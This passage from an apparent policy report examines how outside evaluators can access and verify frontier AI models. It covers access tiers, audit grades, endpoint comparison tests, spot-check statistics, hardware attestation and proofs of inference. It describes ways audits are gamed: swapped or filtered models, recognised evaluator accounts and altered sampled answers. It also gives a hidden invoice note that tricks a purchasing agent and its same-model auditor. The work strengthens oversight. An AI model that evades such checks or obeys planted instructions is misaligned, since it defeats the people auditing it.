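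Comparing the reviewed system with the deployed one is harder still without the developer's help. An evaluator can buy ordinary access after release and repeat some of the tests, preferably from an account the developer doesn't recognise. If the released model refuses more often, the cause may be a filter the developer had switched off for the evaluation, so the comparison needs at least one round of testing before release with the public filters on. Huawei's four British operators were running five versions of one product, and a model may also vary between apps and cloud services, so it would be unwise to check only one.

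EY also counted how often Huawei was late in giving the centre what it had asked for. Huawei was late with five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests in 2019, and with six of nine hardware requests in 2020. The board did not think the 2020 delays had harmed the centre's work, but it published the figures anyway. An AI evaluator could also count and publish the requests that a developer fulfilled late, fulfilled in part or refused. Doing so would reveal no trade secrets, and it would work however often the model changed.

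## How do the structured-access proposals compare?

Developers usually have a reason for refusing an evaluator's request. The Frontier Model Forum lists training data and model weights as property that an assessment must protect. It wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any, and it warns that detailed documents about a model's safeguards could help someone get around them. Stolen weights are a particular worry because a thief could run the model without any of the developer's filters, as Brundage and colleagues note. They add that privacy law limits who may see some datasets, and that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

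Even limited access can reveal proprietary information. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returned. They also point out that an evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, that a dishonest evaluator could plan a real cyberattack with a model that never refuses requests, and that supervising visitors takes staff time. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, likewise lists trade secrets and controls against misuse among the things outside access can jeopardise.

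It is hard to say how often any of this happens. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), collects examples. In the most relevant one, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the other examples don't involve evaluators, and Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The LLaMA leak is a good argument against handing out copies of a model, but a much weaker one against letting people test a model on the developer's servers.

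### From customers to auditors

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes an alternative to publishing AI systems openly. The developer lets people use a model at arm's length, usually through a cloud service, but restricts what they can do with it and prevents them from modifying or reverse-engineering it. *Sharing powerful AI models*, a forum post that introduced the idea, gives OpenAI's GPT-3 API as an early example and says structured access should allow safety research as well as prevent misuse.

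In this arrangement the developer protects the public from the user. That makes sense when the user is a customer, but it is awkward when the user is an auditor who is there to check the developer.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, proposed giving outside researchers the minimum access they need through an API. Somebody has to decide what the minimum is, often before the researcher knows where the work will lead, and the obvious candidate is the company that runs the API. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) instead recommended an independently mediated programme, along with clear and stable model versions. A mediator could decide whom to admit instead of the developer, though the developer would presumably still run the model.

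### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turned these ideas into a scale with three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning; versions from different stages of training; a version that does not refuse; a switch for the filters | System prompt; topics in the training data; a list of safeguards and how well they perform; statements about internal test results | Minor updates and low-risk models |
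| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning; output probabilities; control over sampling; the filters' responses | Settings used when the model runs; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom formula; full access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on employees' access | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

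Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. Charnock and colleagues regard AL2 as "clearly within reach" for the big developers. They found no case of outsiders testing a closed model with AL3's white-box access, and they propose AL3 partly for when better privacy tools exist.

They also explain how the parts of an agreement affect each other. An evaluator with one week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports. A developer that can't give the evaluator more time could partly make up for it by sharing output probabilities, which reduce the sampling needed. But documentation can't replace white-box access if the aim is to find a backdoor.

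The scale gives evaluators and developers a much-needed common vocabulary. It describes what the developer hands over but gives little guidance on how to check it. At AL1, the developer may answer only yes or no when asked whether its own tests contradict the evaluator's findings. At AL3, it supplies the full reports, which is much better, but the evaluator still can't tell whether it has received all of them.

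### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade what an auditor can justifiably conclude. They apply the levels to a whole company because they think an audit can accurately describe a model and still misjudge the risk. They give several examples. The auditor may examine the company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal tool. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry out the same work in small pieces as part of an agent. A company with a well-defended public API may store its weights carelessly.

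An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests one system through an API and reads a limited set of documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks.

AAL-2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and reads records of how the company made decisions. The auditor also compares statistical "signatures" of the audited and deployed models to see whether they match. These checks should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not a secret training run or a problem in a system outside the sample.

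An AAL-3 audit would last years and cost several million dollars annually. Auditors could examine any system or decision, and would check the company's records of computing power against its declared training runs. Someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. AAL-4 is for situations in which the stakes are too high to trust the company, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Several separately chosen teams would make unannounced inspections and take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering.

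In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and AAL-3 in early 2027 at best. METR's standing access at Anthropic already resembles AAL-3 in being open-ended and unpaid. But it consists of six people working there by invitation, which is far short of the several teams with authority to look anywhere that AAL-3 would involve.

Under the scheme, auditors should also draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without a good reason, much as financial auditors do, and an independent mediator should settle disputes quickly. None of the access levels comes with equivalent rules.

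### Protecting the model from the evaluator

The RUSI paper, by Hurel and colleagues, draws on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project. The paper adopts Charnock and colleagues' access levels and adds a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk, from model theft to credentials that still work after the evaluation ends.

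In Hurel and colleagues' ratings, permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access overall, while ordinary queries and evaluation results are among the least dangerous. Ordinary queries still carry a high risk of jailbreaks and a medium risk of theft, since someone can train an imitation on a model's answers. Hurel and colleagues conclude that developers should match protections to the particular risk rather than restrict access across the board. This is sensible, though the ratings are expert opinion, and they call them indicative.

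The matrix covers threats from spies, criminals, competitors and careless or compromised evaluators. It has no category for a developer that misleads an evaluator, because that was outside the project's purpose, but the omission affects the remedies. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list, including interfaces that permit only the queries an agreed test requires. A developer that followed this advice would make its model more secure and gain even more control over the evaluation.

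Hurel and colleagues would have the developer review the pattern of an evaluator's queries, because someone copying a model has to ask it a great many questions. This conflicts directly with the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, who want test environments in which the company can't observe or influence the tests, because a company that sees the questions can prepare for them. Both concerns are reasonable. A third party could perhaps watch for signs of copying and show the developer only the suspicious sessions, although this would require trusting the third party.

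The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment as a complement to internal work and distinguishes three purposes: confirmation, where assessors check the developer's own tests and reasoning; robustness testing, where they apply different methods, usually ones they choose; and supplementation, where they provide skills or staff the developer lacks. The forum would also let internal staff do some robustness testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests, but this would do little to reassure anyone who distrusts the company as a whole.

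When discussing how to confirm test results, the forum makes a better case for openness than its general advice about minimum information suggests. It reports that replication often reveals subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original test or a model that is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. To replicate a test, an assessor may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The forum acknowledges that these are often difficult to provide, partly because they may expose company secrets.

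Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also worry about theft, and rank threats by the attacker's skill and by how deliberate the act would have to be. An API key posted online by accident is at the bottom of both scales, and espionage by a state is at the top. They also consider that the company might swap in a cleaned-up model for the test. They propose hashing the model beforehand and recording the hash in a tamper-evident log. If someone outside the company checked the hash, this would expose a developer that registered one model and submitted another for testing, but not one that gave its customers a different model.

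Tlaie and Farrell would rather have evaluators work on site, where the company can keep control of its weights. They thought this would be unfeasible as a general rule without a global authority, because governments might regard foreign inspectors as spies, but they expected that voluntary visits could happen. METR has since made such visits to OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are possible at least when the evaluator and the company are in the same country.

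### Who audits, with what, and on whose evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, grade the auditor's independence rather than its access. They cover audits of AI agents that do jobs such as checking invoices, carried out by people or by other agents. Each audit gets three grades from 0 to 3, and the lowest is its overall grade.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what do the two systems share? | Evidence: who could have altered it? |
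|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools, filters and hosting | Anyone; it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The company that runs the agent or supplies its model |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Nobody can alter it unnoticed after signing, but a provider could invent it beforehand |
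| 3 | A body that a regulator or other third party appoints and pays | No component that has learned from data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produced it |

The substrate grade matters when the auditor is itself an AI. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a note that tricks a purchasing agent into ignoring a suspicious invoice. An auditing agent built on the same model will probably be tricked too when it reads the note, and adding five more such agents won't help much.

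Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of shared failures from reliability engineering. If each system misses one fault in ten and the misses are unrelated, an agent and its auditor both miss only one fault in 100. But if 90% of the misses come from a weakness they share, 9% of all faults get past the agent and any number of auditors on the same substrate.

They also calculate how many independent auditors a panel is equivalent to. For *n* auditors whose misses have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, the number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Earlier research found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to about 2.3. Using models from different vendors therefore helps less than one might hope, so the top grade requires checks that don't depend on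 a learned model, such as an arithmetic check that an invoice matches its purchase order.

The judges in that research rated text, so the figure may not apply to audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander also concede that the same data fit a different model, in which some faults are harder to spot than others. In that model, fewer than 1% of faults would get past all nine reviewers, compared with 4.6% if a shared weakness caused the correlation. Determining which model is right requires studying three or more reviewers at once.

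The paper then compares whole audits, using assumed rather than measured numbers. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding, while an in-house team with a different model family and better evidence manages 51.6%. This is a useful warning that hiring outsiders may not be enough. However, the calculation assumes that an outside firm reports 90% of what it finds even when the audited company pays it. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors paid by the companies they audited disclosed at most about one violation in eight, so the calculation probably understates how much it matters who pays the auditor.

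The evidence grade doesn't cover completeness, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each important record to come with a statement of what it was drawn from, whether the recording finished, and what was excluded and why. Without that statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain at the start how it had searched for the 285 transcripts it first gave the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion. The investigation as a whole would probably get a grade of 1 at best, since it relied on logs OpenAI kept and an AI analyst OpenAI had built.

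### What a higher level leaves unchanged

The table below compares the proposals. The last three columns show whether an evaluator could check each matter without taking the developer's word for it. Those entries involve some judgement, because most of the proposals don't address the question directly.

| Proposal | Who hosts the model | Who supplies the tools | Who keeps the logs | Who chooses the tests | Identity | Integrity | Completeness |
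|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Developer | Developer | Not specified | Researcher | No | No | No |
| Charnock and colleagues, AL1 to AL3 | Developer | Mostly developer | Mostly developer | Evaluator | No | No | Slightly, at AL3 |
| Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Developer | Both | Developer | Auditor | Partly, at AAL-2 | Partly, at AAL-2 | Only in sampled areas |
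| Brundage and colleagues, AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Developer, with constant monitoring | Both | Developer, with protection against tampering | Auditors | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Hurel and colleagues | Developer | Developer | Both | Both, by agreement | No | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developer | Both | Not specified | Depends on the purpose | No | Partly, by replication | No |
| Tlaie and Farrell | Developer or a secure remote server | Both | A shared log | Evaluator | Partly | Partly | No |
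| Ghanem and Al-Bander | Not specified | Auditor, at high grades | An outside witness, from grade 2 | Auditor | At grade 3 | Partly from grade 2 | Requires a statement |

Moving from AL1 to AL3 gives an evaluator far more to inspect without changing who hosts the model or who produces the records. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a hidden filter is making a model seem safer than it is. At AL1, the developer provides a switch and says that it turns the filters off. At AL2, the evaluator can also see how the filters respond, and at AL3 can inspect the filters themselves. But if the developer has left an undisclosed filter running, it may be no easier to find at AL3 than at AL1, unless it shows up as a mismatch between the model's activations and its answers.

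Ghanem and Al-Bander make much the same point about evidence. An auditor with full white-box access to records that the provider could have altered still scores only 1. An evaluator with less access, such as an anonymous customer account, may have better grounds for thinking that it is testing the model other customers get.

Raising the access level therefore makes most sense when an evaluator can't answer a question with the access it has. An evaluator that doesn't trust the answers would do better to ask for a second source of evidence, or for control over part of the equipment.

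### A few insiders or many outsiders?

Developers are unlikely to give every evaluator deep access, because each one adds to the risk of a leak. If each evaluator had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, a developer would face a risk of about 2% with two evaluators and about 18% with twenty. Deep audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-3 costs several million dollars a year, which would pay for at least five AAL-1 audits and probably more.

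Many outsiders with ordinary access are better at finding faults that depend on a clever idea. If twenty evaluators who think differently each have a 10% chance of discovering a particular jailbreak, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find it. Outsiders with ordinary access are also harder for a company to influence, since most have no special access to lose.

But adding evaluators doesn't help if they all depend on the same faulty source, and the same is true of auditing agents that share a model. Twenty organisations that use one developer's API have independent ideas and budgets, but they get all their evidence through that API. If a hidden filter on the server blocks the jailbreak during the test, all twenty will miss it. Someone inside the company has a better chance of noticing the filter, by reading the server's settings or talking to the engineer who installed it.

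*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns of a growing gap between the models that employees can use and those available to outsiders. It argues that safety researchers should make closing this gap a top priority, so that outsiders can direct large amounts of AI labour at safety problems. The gap also affects audits, because when a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, the public depends entirely on the few people whom the company allows to test it.

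A small embedded team would therefore do the most good by checking what outsiders can't see, such as which model is running, which filters are on and whether the logs are complete. It could publish the results so that other evaluators know what they are testing, and leave those evaluators much of the search for jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities. The team might still become too friendly with the company or make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues require several separately chosen teams only at AAL-4, but back-checks like those in Gujarat would be worth having well below that level.

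## Can a model's identity and answers be verified without trusting the developer?

An embedded team can read a server's settings, but most evaluators have nobody inside the company. They can instead compare the answers they get through the audit interface with the answers ordinary customers get. If the developer has given evaluators an unusually cautious model, the two sets of answers should differ.

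Asking a model to identify itself and matching its answers word for word are both unreliable checks. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could usually name their developer but gave technical details such as their size correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity also generally worked. To test word-for-word matching, they set two open-weight models to always pick the most likely word, then put 100 questions to their own copies and to commercial services. The answers never matched exactly, because arithmetic results vary slightly across hardware and software.

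### Do two endpoints run the same model?

An endpoint is an address where a server answers requests for a model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two endpoints statistically:

1. The tester picks 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asks both endpoints to continue each one about ten times.
2. For every pair of continuations of the same passage, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token.
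3. The tester calculates a distance, *W*₁ + *W*₂ − 2*B*. Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the average number of matches between two continuations from the same endpoint, and *B* is the average between continuations from different endpoints.
4. The tester shuffles the continuations between the endpoints many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the endpoints differ.

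Suppose two continuations from the same endpoint match in 12 of 50 positions on average, while two from different endpoints match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both endpoints ran the same model in the same way, the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a typical change 77% of the time. The changes were watermarking and quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning on programming data, even though it used only Wikipedia passages. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two such results by chance.

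A dishonest provider can make the test much weaker by changing only some answers. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a quantized version, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model.

Newer tests are better at detecting when a provider substitutes another model in only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Its false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. But an evaluator needs a copy of the claimed model to calculate how likely each response is.

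Nobody outside the developer has a reference copy of a closed model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) instead used the developer's official endpoint as the reference for testing unofficial services that claimed to offer models such as GPT-5. It found that some of their answers differed statistically from the official ones. It also warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the questions asked. An evaluator auditing OpenAI can't trust OpenAI's own endpoint as a reference in this way.

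The evaluator can still run a narrower but useful check by comparing the audit endpoint's behaviour with the public one's. As with repeating tests after release, this requires an account the developer doesn't recognise as the evaluator's and the same filters on both endpoints. Any difference could still have an innocent cause, but if the behaviour matches, that would show that evaluators and customers were getting similar answers to those prompts that week. The check isn't possible for a model that the company uses only internally, because it has no public endpoint.

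### How many answers should an evaluator check?

Comparing endpoints can reveal a broad difference in behaviour but will probably miss a handful of altered answers. To look for those, an evaluator could check a random sample of answers against what the model actually produced.

Suppose someone has altered a share *q* of the answers, and the evaluator can independently verify *n* of them. Each checked answer has a 1 − *q* chance of being unaltered, so the chance of catching at least one alteration is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If 2% of the answers are altered and the evaluator checks 150, the chance is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. Checking 50 gives about 64%. For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs roughly 3/*q* checks.

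It is encouraging that as few as 150 checks can be enough, but a developer with something to hide would choose which answers to alter. If an agent misbehaves in six of 10,000 transcripts and someone rewrites only those six, *q* is 0.06% and the evaluator needs about 5,000 checks. An evaluator who knows where trouble is likely should therefore check more there.

The formula also assumes that the developer can't tell which answers the evaluator will check. Godinot and colleagues' version accounts for the possibility that it can. If each check goes unrecognised with probability *r*, the chance of catching an alteration is 1 − (1 − *rq*)^*n*. With 150 checks and 2% of answers altered, that chance falls from 95% when the developer recognises no checks to 78% when *r* is 0.5 and 26% when *r* is 0.1.

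Even that may be too hopeful, because the formula treats the checks as independent. A developer is more likely to recognise an account than a single question. If there is a 50% chance that the developer has recognised the evaluator's account and answers every check question from it honestly, the chance of catching anything can't exceed 50%, however many questions the evaluator sends. Sending thousands may even make the account easier to recognise.

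The other assumption is that an independent source of the model's true answers exists. A regulator auditing a bank's loan model can apply for a loan as an ordinary customer and see whether the decision is the same. For an open-weight language model, the evaluator can run a copy, though its wording may still differ for innocent reasons. For a closed model, the only source is the developer. The evaluator can't infer what the model said from the correct answer to a question, because models make mistakes.

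### When the company knows the questions

Researchers have studied how much an auditor can learn when the company may cheat, mostly through fairness audits of models that make yes-or-no decisions. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced the manipulation-proof audit, whose fairness estimate would stay accurate even if the company changed its model afterward, as long as the new model gave the same answers to the audited questions.

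An auditor can easily verify a very simple model without trusting its developer. For example, if a bank approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs, an auditor can find the right one with ten questions by halving the range each time. The bank then can't change the rule without contradicting one of its ten answers.

A flexible model can give an auditor the expected answers and do almost anything on other questions. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot and others worked out conditions under which no efficient audit can be manipulation-proof, and concluded that a company with a large-capacity model can always game such an audit without losing much accuracy. They tested this on models for tabular data. Language models are far more flexible, so the problem is presumably worse for them. The paper recommends giving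 regulators more than black-box access, or requiring companies to provide certificates that an auditor can check.

### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues' August 2026 paper takes a different approach, in which the company never learns which of its answers the auditor has read. The setting is a regulator that can force a company to follow a protocol, and a company willing to falsify any answer. For a bank's loan model, the audit would go like this:

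1. The regulator and the bank agree on a pool of, say, 2,000 applicants who resemble the bank's real customers.
2. The bank runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the regulator a digest, a short string that fixes the contents of the table without revealing them, so the bank can't change a decision later.
3. The regulator secretly picks 400 of the applicants at random and adds a few whose true decisions it already knows.
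4. For each applicant, the regulator sends an encrypted request that selects one part of the table. The bank's computer multiplies the whole table by the encrypted request and returns an encrypted result that only the regulator can read. Cryptographers call this private information retrieval.
5. The regulator calculates the difference in approval rates between two groups and checks the decisions it already knew.

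The bank doesn't know which answers are among the 400, so it can't adjust only those to pass and has to make the whole pool look fair.

In an ordinary audit, a company must change at least (*g* − *t*) × *s* answers to pass, where *g* is the true gap between the groups, *t* is the largest gap allowed, and *s* is the size of the smaller group among the audited people. Under the new protocol, Godinot and colleagues put the number at (*g* − *t* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*s*)) × *S*, where *S* is the size of the smaller group in the whole pool and *δ* is the risk of failing that the company will accept.

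One test used COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants. The simulated company had a gap of 16.4 percentage points between racial groups, and the limit was half that. In an ordinary audit, the company needed to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and a regulator with 50 known answers caught it 68% of the time. Under the protocol, it changed 156 of 2,778, and the regulator caught it 90% of the time.

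The real improvement is probably smaller. A bigger pool doesn't help the regulator by itself, because the company still has to change the same share of answers. The gain comes from the square-root term, a safety margin the company adds because it can't predict which answers the regulator will draw. In all seven published tests, this margin was larger than the gap allowed, so the simulated company erased its whole gap instead of half of it. But the theorem shows only that this margin is enough to pass, not that it is necessary. By a standard statistical approximation, the company in the COMPAS test would need about 94 changes to reach its target of an 80% chance of passing. The regulator would then catch it about 75% of the time, only slightly better than 68%.

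The protocol does poorly when one group is small or the hidden gap is tiny. In a test on hate-speech detection, the smaller group made up 8% of the pool and the gap was under one percentage point. Even with 50 known answers, the regulator caught the cheating less than 3% of the time.

With the cryptography, retrieving one answer from an eight-gigabyte table takes only about 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes of data. Running the model on the whole pool instead of just the audited part adds more overhead. That overhead hardly matters for loan decisions, but it would matter a lot for AI agents that spend hours on each task.

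The method also requires the regulator to have true answers from another source, and Godinot and colleagues suggest human labellers or the company's public interface. If the regulator has none, a company could fill the table using a different model from the one its customers get, and the regulator could not tell.

### Attestation by hardware

Confidential computing could reduce the need for known answers by showing which software is running. A processor with this feature keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory that the rest of the machine can't read. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software someone has inspected, ideally software with a reproducible build.

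Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design of this kind, developed with the security firm Pattern Labs. A security chip measures each stage of start-up, and a separate key server releases the keys that decrypt the model's weights only if the measurements match approved software. Anthropic calls the design an early sketch and intends it to protect weights and customer data from theft. An evaluator could use the same measurements to check which software and weights a server had loaded.

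What an attestation proves to an outsider depends on who runs the key server and approves the software. If Anthropic does both, the outsider learns only that Anthropic is running software it approved. Anthropic says it is exploring letting other parties validate the code and run their own key servers, which would be much more useful to an evaluator. An attestation would also need to cover the API server, which handles each prompt before it reaches the model. Otherwise someone could add a hidden instruction there, and the attestation for the model's server would still be valid.

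Confidential computing doesn't slow models down much. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a small model, on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second. With a single request it produced 15% fewer, and the wait for the first token rose by 9% to 16%.

Cai and colleagues point out that this moves the evaluator's trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. The evaluator also has to trust whoever can physically reach the machine. Nvidia says the H100's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Anthropic's sketch relies on its computing suppliers to secure the data centre. This is reasonable if the likely attacker is a hacker in another country, but in an audit the developer is the one who might cheat, and it may own the data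 centre. An evaluator would be better protected if the developer rented its servers, because the developer would then probably need the cloud company's help to tamper with the hardware.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies confidential computing to audits. The evaluator would study a model inside a protected environment, through a standard interface that provides signals from the model's internals without revealing its weights. A "governed egress pipeline" would control what the evaluator could take out. The design has three versions, which divide trust between the parties differently.

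The design addresses both the developer's fear of theft and the evaluator's fear of doctored results, which most access proposals don't. The paper describes the underlying confidential computing as ready for use, but the part specific to evaluations still has to be built and tested. The exit controls also need care, because if the developer could decide what counts as a leak, it would have something close to a redaction right built into the software.

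### Proving an answer

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that those weights generated the reply from the given prompt. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, and if the cryptography is sound, nobody can practically produce a valid proof for a false claim.

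Until recently, such proofs required far too much computation for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites work in which proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took close to 15 minutes, and a more recent system that proved 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from FAR.AI, says researchers have been making these proofs more practical over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible within the coming years.

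In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at several universities and companies released FlashProve, a prototype that works on a much larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that FlashProve lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify that companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

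*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

| Step | Cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
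| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra computing compared with ordinary use | About 72 times per chip, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Proofs could make spot checks of a closed model independent of the developer, which they otherwise are not. No company is likely to multiply its computing bill by 72 to prove every answer, but an evaluator needs proofs for only a sample. The evaluator would collect all the answers first, then pick 150 at random and demand proofs for those. If each request had 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce the proofs in about 23 minutes. A developer that had altered 2% of all the answers would have a 95% chance of failing to prove at least one of the 150.

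This would work only if the developer's ordinary servers did the arithmetic the same way as the prover and recorded any random choices. Otherwise the developer might be unable to prove an honest answer. Long tasks also take much more computation to prove. At the same speed, proving one hacking attempt of 100 million tokens, the larger budget in the UK AISI test that OpenAI cited, would take an H100 ten and a half days.

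Some faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to a record of the whole calculation and then reveal one path through it for checking. This gives less assurance than a proof of the entire calculation. For Llama 2 7B, a small model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. The newer method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and it includes the weights along the path. Developers may dislike revealing even those weights.

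Proofs could also show an evaluator that a fine-tuning job ran as requested. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one step of a common, resource-efficient kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. Proving a 100-step job would therefore take three to seven hours, which is slow but acceptable for an important test.

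An evaluator using FlashProve must trust its cryptography and the program that checks its proofs. The FlashProve team used Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's main guarantees, and published a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs, but a bug there is more likely to harm the developer than the evaluator. The developer might be unable to prove an honest answer or might leak something about its weights.

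### The same model, somewhere else

The methods protect against different things, and none of them establishes completeness.

| Method | Identity | Integrity | Completeness | Whom the evaluator must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing endpoints | Partly, for the prompts tested | Only if the changes are widespread | No | Whoever provides the reference answers |
| Spot checks | No | Yes, if the developer can't recognise them | No | Whoever provides the true answers |
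| Hidden questions | No | Partly | No | Whoever provides the known answers |
| Attestation | Yes, for the attested server | Yes, for the software it covers | No | The chip maker, the people with physical access and the software's reviewers |
| Proof of inference | Yes, for each answer proved | Yes, for the model's calculation | No | The designers of the cryptography and the verifier |

A "yes" in the identity column means only that a proof can show that the model behind a particular commitment gave a particular answer. A developer could commit to a cautious model for the audit and serve customers a different one, and every proof in the audit would still be valid.

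Substituting a different model is fairly easy to prevent when the weights are open. In the LMArena dispute, Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena could have calculated a commitment from the weights Meta released and asked for proofs that matched it, which Meta could not have provided for the customised model.

For a closed model, the evaluator could publish the commitment used in the audit, and customers could occasionally demand proof that an answer came from the committed model. The developer would have to answer each customer before learning whether proof would be demanded. Otherwise, it could use the audited model only when challenged. The proofs would also have to cover the whole prompt, because many products add private instructions to what the user types. A proof that left those out wouldn't show that the product behaved as it did in the audit.

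Attestation could do the same job with less overhead, as long as every server that answers customers takes part. But neither method helps with servers unknown to outsiders. A company might run a more capable model for its own staff, and no customer could demand a proof from it. Finding such a model requires a record of all the company's computers, or people with the authority to search for it.

A developer could also choose a favourable model before committing to anything. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) separates hard manipulation, in which a developer edits a model's parameters, from soft manipulation, in which it trains several models and presents the one that looks best. An auditor with the training data and code would catch the editing, but could retrain the chosen model and get the same result without learning about the others. The paper suggests that developers register in advance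 how they will choose a model, so that auditors with the code and data can check whether they followed the plan.

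## What can the law compel a developer to open?

No one can check an attestation or a proof without the developer's cooperation, but a law can require that cooperation. In the European Union, the European Commission can now demand access to a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) and fine a developer that refuses. No federal law in the United States gives evaluators a comparable right. California requires large developers to disclose a good deal of information, but it doesn't require them to give outsiders access.

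### What the European Commission can demand

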